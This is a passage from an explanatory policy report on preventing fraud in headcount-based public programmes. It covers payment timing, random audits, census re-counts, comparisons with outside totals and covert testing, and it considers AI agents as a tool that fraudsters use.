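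Other regulators have objected to World's payments for scans. In October 2025, Colombia ordered World to close, partly because the payments had influenced people's consent, according to Biometric Update. The Philippines ordered it to stop processing personal data that month, CoinGeek reported. In November, Thailand blocked scans in exchange for cryptocurrency and ordered World to delete the 1.2 million scans it had already collected, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025). The payments may also add to the sale of credentials, because someone who was scanned only for the money has little reason to keep the account.

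On February 13, 2026, before any scans took place, Spain's regulator warned that a planned relaunch in Barcelona could break EU privacy law. PPC Land (2026) notes that the warning was neither a fine nor a finding of a violation. Three days later, the regulator said the relaunch had been postponed, according to MLex.

A public issuer would avoid some of these problems but would still concentrate power. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics. Any issuer could also add public keys that belong to no real person, and a service would accept them, since the proof shows only that a key is on the list. Auditors could compare the number of valid keys with the population. Six million keys in a country with five million adults would need an explanation, but 50,000 false keys would be hard to notice if many real people hadn't enrolled.

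Exclusion is harder to weigh because people without any credential are already shut out of many online services. Adler and colleagues hope that new credentials could help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity for online transactions. But they acknowledge that using such credentials to screen aid applicants could keep out people who qualify. A programme could exclude fewer eligible people by offering another way to apply, such as an interview, but operators of AI agents would use it too if it were easier.

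World has continued to expand despite the regulators. The World Foundation raised $52.5 million to bring World ID to organisations, consumers and AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). In October 2026 it launched tools for banks that include liveness checks and verification of AI agents, as Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. If people come to need World ID for their own bank accounts, they should be less willing to sell it for $30, but losing it or being refused one would also harm them much more.

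## Payment timing, audits and independent counts

A programme can protect itself without deciding whether each applicant is human, which is useful when operators can rent real people's credentials. It can change when and how it pays, trace a random sample of its entries, or compare its total with an independent count.

### Payment rules

In the profit formula, s·b − c − q·L, different payment rules change different terms:

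| Rule | Effect on an operator | Who it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Pay later or in instalments | Lowers s, because the programme has longer to catch a false participant; raises c, because the participant has to stay active | People who need money at once |
| Pay only into an account in the claimant's name | Raises c | People without an account, or who use a relative's |
| Limit claims per account or address | Raises c, because false participants can't share | Large families, hostels, care homes |
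| Pay for completion instead of enrolment | Lowers s and raises c | Weaker students and the colleges that teach them |

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, wait at least five weeks for their first payment while officials check their eligibility and income (National Audit Office, 2020). Many people can't live that long without money, and 57% of households making a new claim took a repayable advance. In July 2018, the government began accepting applications for advances online, partly to relieve hardship.

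Fraudsters could then get money without waiting. UKAuthority reports that officials had identified more than 97,000 suspected false claims for advances by the end of 2019, which implied losses of £98 million to £147 million. The government had expected about £5 million a year. In September 2019, it began requiring a face-to-face interview before an advance. According to the National Audit Office, suspected cases fell from over 15,000 a month in July to just over 2,000 in December. These cases weren't proven, and the interview itself probably reduced them more than the short delay it caused. But the episode shows that a waiting period can fail once a programme makes an exception for people who can't wait.

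Paying benefits in instalments is easier on recipients than making them wait a long time for the money. Weissman, Cerna and Cullinan (2019), in *Incremental Disbursements of Student Financial Aid*, report a trial with nearly 9,000 students at two community college systems in Texas. Some students received their aid refunds every two weeks, and others received the same total aid in the usual one or two lump sums. On average, the instalments neither harmed students nor improved their academic results, though some students could still have been harmed, such as those with rent due in the first week. The system cost more to run than the colleges expected.

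The trial didn't measure fraud, but a simple calculation shows that instalments could reduce losses from it. Suppose a college splits a $3,000 refund into six payments of $500 and, before each one, catches 30% of the false students still enrolled. A false student would collect about $1,030 on average, compared with $2,100 if the college paid everything after the first check. If AI agents did the coursework so well that each check caught only 5%, a false student would collect about $2,520 with instalments and $2,850 with a single payment. Instalments therefore save much less money when the checks are weak.

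The Week's *‘Ghost students’ are stealing millions in student aid* reports that some fake students already submit AI-written homework to avoid being dropped. Federal Student Aid advises colleges to confirm attendance before they issue refunds. At Nevada State University, teachers verify attendance and the cashier's office looks for signs of fraud before it releases the money. The guidance gives no figures for how much fraud these checks prevent.

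A rule that pays only for completion makes a fake student work all term before collecting any money. Giving Compass summarises a study of 12,000 students in six states whose scholarships depended on targets such as earning a set number of credits with at least a C. The scholarships modestly improved students' progress, and the gains lasted. But a student who needs a grant for food can't wait until the end of term. Paying colleges for completion creates a different problem. If the government paid $1,000 for each student who finished, a college with 1,000 students would receive $800,000 if 80% finished and $500,000 if 50% did. A college with the lower rate could raise its income by turning away weak students or by passing everyone. Because agents can do online coursework, the rule works best with a supervised exam.

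Childcare has a similar dispute over attendance. A 2024 rule required American states to pay subsidised childcare providers in advance, based on how many children were enrolled. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Restoring Flexibility in the Child Care and Development Fund (CCDF)* (2026) removed both requirements, partly because states feared fraud. The change took effect only in July 2026. The department had estimated that paying by enrolment would cost $16.5 million a year, about 0.13% of the programme's $12.4 billion budget, but that figure is not an estimate of fraud.

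Payment by attendance makes a provider's income fluctuate when children are absent, and many providers have very thin margins, according to the First Five Years Fund's *Enrollment and Attendance Payment Models*. Costs such as rent stay the same when a child is absent. NAEYC's *What Does the 2026 CCDF Final Rule Change?* explains that states must still make some allowance for occasional absences. A dishonest provider can also invent attendance as easily as enrolment, as the Minnesota meal sites did, so someone other than the provider needs to check who attended.

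Rules about bank accounts are harder for software to get around. Suppose an account costs an operator $100 to obtain. If 50 false claimants share it, it adds $2 to the cost of each, but a limit of two claimants per account raises that to $50. Requiring the account to be in the claimant's name would also force an operator with 500 stolen identities to get 500 accounts past a bank's checks, but it wouldn't stop the use of rented identities.

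The best measured result for a limit comes from the H-1B lottery, where registrations beyond one per worker fell 91% after the government gave each worker a single entry. There is less evidence for rules on account names. GAO's *Combating Fraud* (2026) reports that the Social Security Administration found suspicious changes to people's bank details, concluded that some of its controls weren't working, and tightened its procedures. GAO doesn't say how much money this saved.

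### Random audits

Unlike payment rules, a random audit can reveal how many false participants a roll contains. Suppose an auditor picks 300 entries at random, visits each one and finds a real person every time. If a share p of the roll were false, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the roll is false. If a random sample of n entries contains no false ones, the 95% upper bound on the false share is about 3/n.

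The bound hardly depends on the size of the roll, but 1% of a roll of 50 million is 500,000 people. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 visits. At $100 each, they would cost $300,000, which is cheap for a large national programme.

The sample has to be random because the calculation assumes that every entry has the same chance of selection. A provider that chose the files would choose those of real people. An auditor who picked the most suspicious entries might recover more money, but couldn't use the result to estimate the false share of the whole roll. The auditor also can't ignore people who are hard to find, because if 15 of the 300 never turned up, up to 5% of the sample could be false.

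The auditor also has to trace people in person, because agents can now answer letters and phone calls. If a check catches only a fraction t of the false entries it examines, the upper bound rises to 3/(n·t). For example, if agents replied convincingly to nine out of ten letters sent to false participants, 300 satisfactory replies would show only that the false share was below about 10%. A visit can find a real person even when the identity is rented, so the auditor should also ask whether that person knows about the claim and received the money.

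Audits deter fraud if the expected loss, q·L, is larger than the gain. If an auditor checks 2% of entries and recognises every false one, a $1,000 false claim is profitable on average unless getting caught costs the operator more than $50,000, including repayment. At an audit rate of 10%, the threshold is $10,000. Operators abroad may never pay either amount, so their claims have to be audited before payment, which lowers s instead.

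A provider can lose much more from being caught once. Suppose a school has 1,000 real pupils and 50 false ones, and the false ones bring in $400,000 a year. An auditor who traces 30 pupils at random has about a 77% chance of finding at least one false pupil. If auditors visit one school in ten each year, the school has about a 7.7% chance of being caught that year, and padding its roll loses money on average only if getting caught costs more than about $5.2 million. If they visit every school, that figure falls to about $520,000. More frequent audits are probably better than enormous fines, because a $5 million fine could close the school and hurt its real pupils.

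GAO cites large estimates of deterrence from other fields. After one whistleblower lawsuit over healthcare fraud, the government recovered $275 million, and a partnership of public agencies and insurers put the savings from deterred fraud at $2.6 billion to $5.9 billion. The range is so wide partly because these estimates compare actual spending with a guess at what spending would have been otherwise.

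### Counting again from scratch

An audit that starts from a roll can't find real people who are missing from it. A post-enumeration survey measures both how many people were missed and how many were wrongly included. After the 2020 US census, interviewers listed homes and people from scratch in about 10,000 blocks and asked where each person had lived on census day, according to the Census Bureau (2021). The bureau then matched the answers to the census.

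This gives two numbers. One is the share of census entries that are correct, and the other is the match rate, meaning the share of people in the survey who are also in the census. The population estimate is

(listed count × share correctly listed) ÷ match rate

Suppose a town's census lists 10,000 people, and 92% of the entries are correct, meaning that 9,200 are real people counted once and in the right place. If the census also contains 96% of the people the survey found, it probably contains about 96% of the whole population. The population would then be about 9,200 / 0.96, or 9,583. The census has 800 wrong entries and misses about 383 people, so its total is about 417 too high.

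The formula assumes that the census and the survey find people independently. If another 500 residents hid from both, the estimate would still be 9,583. Local officials who helped with both could also supply the same invented people to each. As the National Academies explain, the Census Bureau keeps the two operations separate and gives the survey its own address list. It also allows for differences in how hard groups such as renters and homeowners are to count. An operator who submits false census forms can't plan for the survey unless the list of chosen blocks leaks.

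The Census Bureau reported that, according to the survey, the 2020 census overcounted Puerto Rico's population by a net 174,000 people, or 5.7%, and contained 319,000 erroneous entries. The census must therefore have missed at least 145,000 people. Erroneous entries include duplicates and people born after census day, so their number doesn't measure fraud.

The survey found no statistically significant error in the national total, but it found significant errors in 14 states. The National Academies cite a simulation in which Minnesota and Rhode Island each lost a House seat once those 14 states' counts were corrected. The survey takes more than two years, so it's too slow to stop a payment.

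### Comparing a roll with outside totals

A comparison with existing records is usually faster. For the national population, the Census Bureau adds up births, subtracts deaths and adds net migration, and it uses Medicare records for the oldest people. The 2020 census was 0.35% below the bureau's middle estimate, but the bureau's low and high estimates differ by about 4.7 million people. The comparison would therefore expose a population that had quadrupled on paper, but not the addition of a million invented Americans. The bureau also can't make this comparison reliably for each state, because its figures on moves between states aren't accurate enough.

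The same idea works for a single provider. Suppose a school claims 900 pupils in six year groups of 150:

| Outside figure | What is normal elsewhere | Pupils implied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 local births a year | Nearly all local children attend | About 600 |
| 450 lunches a day | 75% of pupils eat lunch | 600 |
| 180,000 kWh of electricity a year | 300 kWh per pupil | 600 |
| 90 final-year pupils sit the exam | 90% of the year group | 100 in the final year, or 600 in all |

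Any one of these gaps could have an innocent explanation, such as packed lunches or solar panels, but four that agree would justify a visit. This method would probably miss a school with only 30 false pupils, though.

An independent figure should come from someone who gains nothing by inflating it. Meal counts are a poor check when the government also pays for each meal. Electricity use is a better check because someone has to pay for every unit, and a supervised exam is better still because software can't take it in person.

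Programmes can also match individual names with death records. GAO reports that the inspector general of the US agency that insures private pensions found the agency had improperly paid $1.1 million to 56 dead people. The health insurance marketplace checks for deaths when people apply and twice a year afterwards. According to GAO, the later checks end coverage only for people in single-member households, so a dead parent can stay on a family's policy until the family reports the death.

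### Tests with invented applicants

GAO's test with invented insurance customers measured the success rate s for one kind of applicant, not the share of entries on the roll that are false. Such a test also can't show how the programme would handle stolen identities, which auditors can't properly use without the owners' consent.

AI agents could make these tests routine. An agency could send 400 applicants instead of 20 and vary one detail at a time, such as whether the applicant supplies a forged document. If the programme approved 90%, the agency would know the true rate to within about three percentage points. If it approved none of 300, the agency could use the 3/n rule to estimate that the success rate is below about 1%. Monthly tests could show when a new AI model begins to get past an old check. GAO already advises managers to test their controls covertly and suggests that AI could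 simulate how criminals might exploit a programme.

The agency would have to cancel the applications before they took anyone's place or money. It should also send eligible volunteers through the same checks, because otherwise it could get a perfect result by rejecting everybody.

### Shared accounts, devices and timing

Programmes can look for claims that share a bank account, device or phone number, or that arrive in a burst. The health insurance marketplace looks for brokers with more login sessions than one person could generate in a working day, which may mean several people are sharing a login. In March 2024, it began requiring brokers to log in again every 12 hours instead of every 30 days. Officials told GAO that sessions per broker then fell sharply, which they took as a sign of less sharing. But some brokers may have spread their work across more accounts, and complaints about unauthorised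 enrolments kept rising.

Operators can avoid detection by varying these details, but some are harder to vary than others. An agent can change its timing and writing style for almost nothing. Devices cost a little more. An operator with 500 false unemployment claimants who puts five on each $50 phone would spend $5,000, or $10 per claimant, to collect benefits worth about $7,800 each. Separate bank accounts are much harder to get, and the operator usually has to pool the money afterwards. Investigators are therefore likely to learn more from where the money goes than from which browser submitted the form.

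A claimant's history can also help detect fraud. According to Federal Student Aid, the University of Arizona reviews students with unusual enrolment records to check whether they joined several colleges only to collect refunds. Such a review could detect fraud even if every application came from a different device, though it also flags real students who have dropped out repeatedly.

Random audits can show how much these methods miss. If a programme traces 300 of the 100,000 entries it hasn't flagged and finds six false ones, it probably has about 2,000 undetected false participants. It can then look at how those six got through.

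### Who should do what

In GAO's *A Framework for Managing Fraud Risks in Federal Programs* (2015), the main responsibility belongs to a programme's own managers. The framework has four parts, which a headcount-based programme might divide up like this:

| Part of the framework | Work for the programme | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Create a unit with the authority to manage fraud risks | Senior managers |
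| Assess | Find the steps that agents make cheaper, and decide how much fraud is tolerable | The unit, with advice from the inspector general |
| Design and implement | Set payment rules, limits and detection methods | Programme staff |
| Evaluate and adapt | Run random audits and covert tests, then change what fails | The unit, with outside auditors checking its results |

Of 24 federal agencies that GAO surveyed for a 2023 report, a third did no regular monitoring or evaluation, and half didn't regularly make changes based on results.

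GAO also warns against tying pay or budgets to a single measure of fraud. An office rewarded for convictions might wait for crimes instead of preventing them, even though a British review found that prevention returned about four times as much per pound spent as enforcement. An office rewarded for rejecting applications would have a reason to reject real people. Britain's Public Sector Fraud Authority asks a panel of experts to check the savings that public bodies report. The US Education Department's estimate of how much student aid theft it has prevented would benefit from a similar review.
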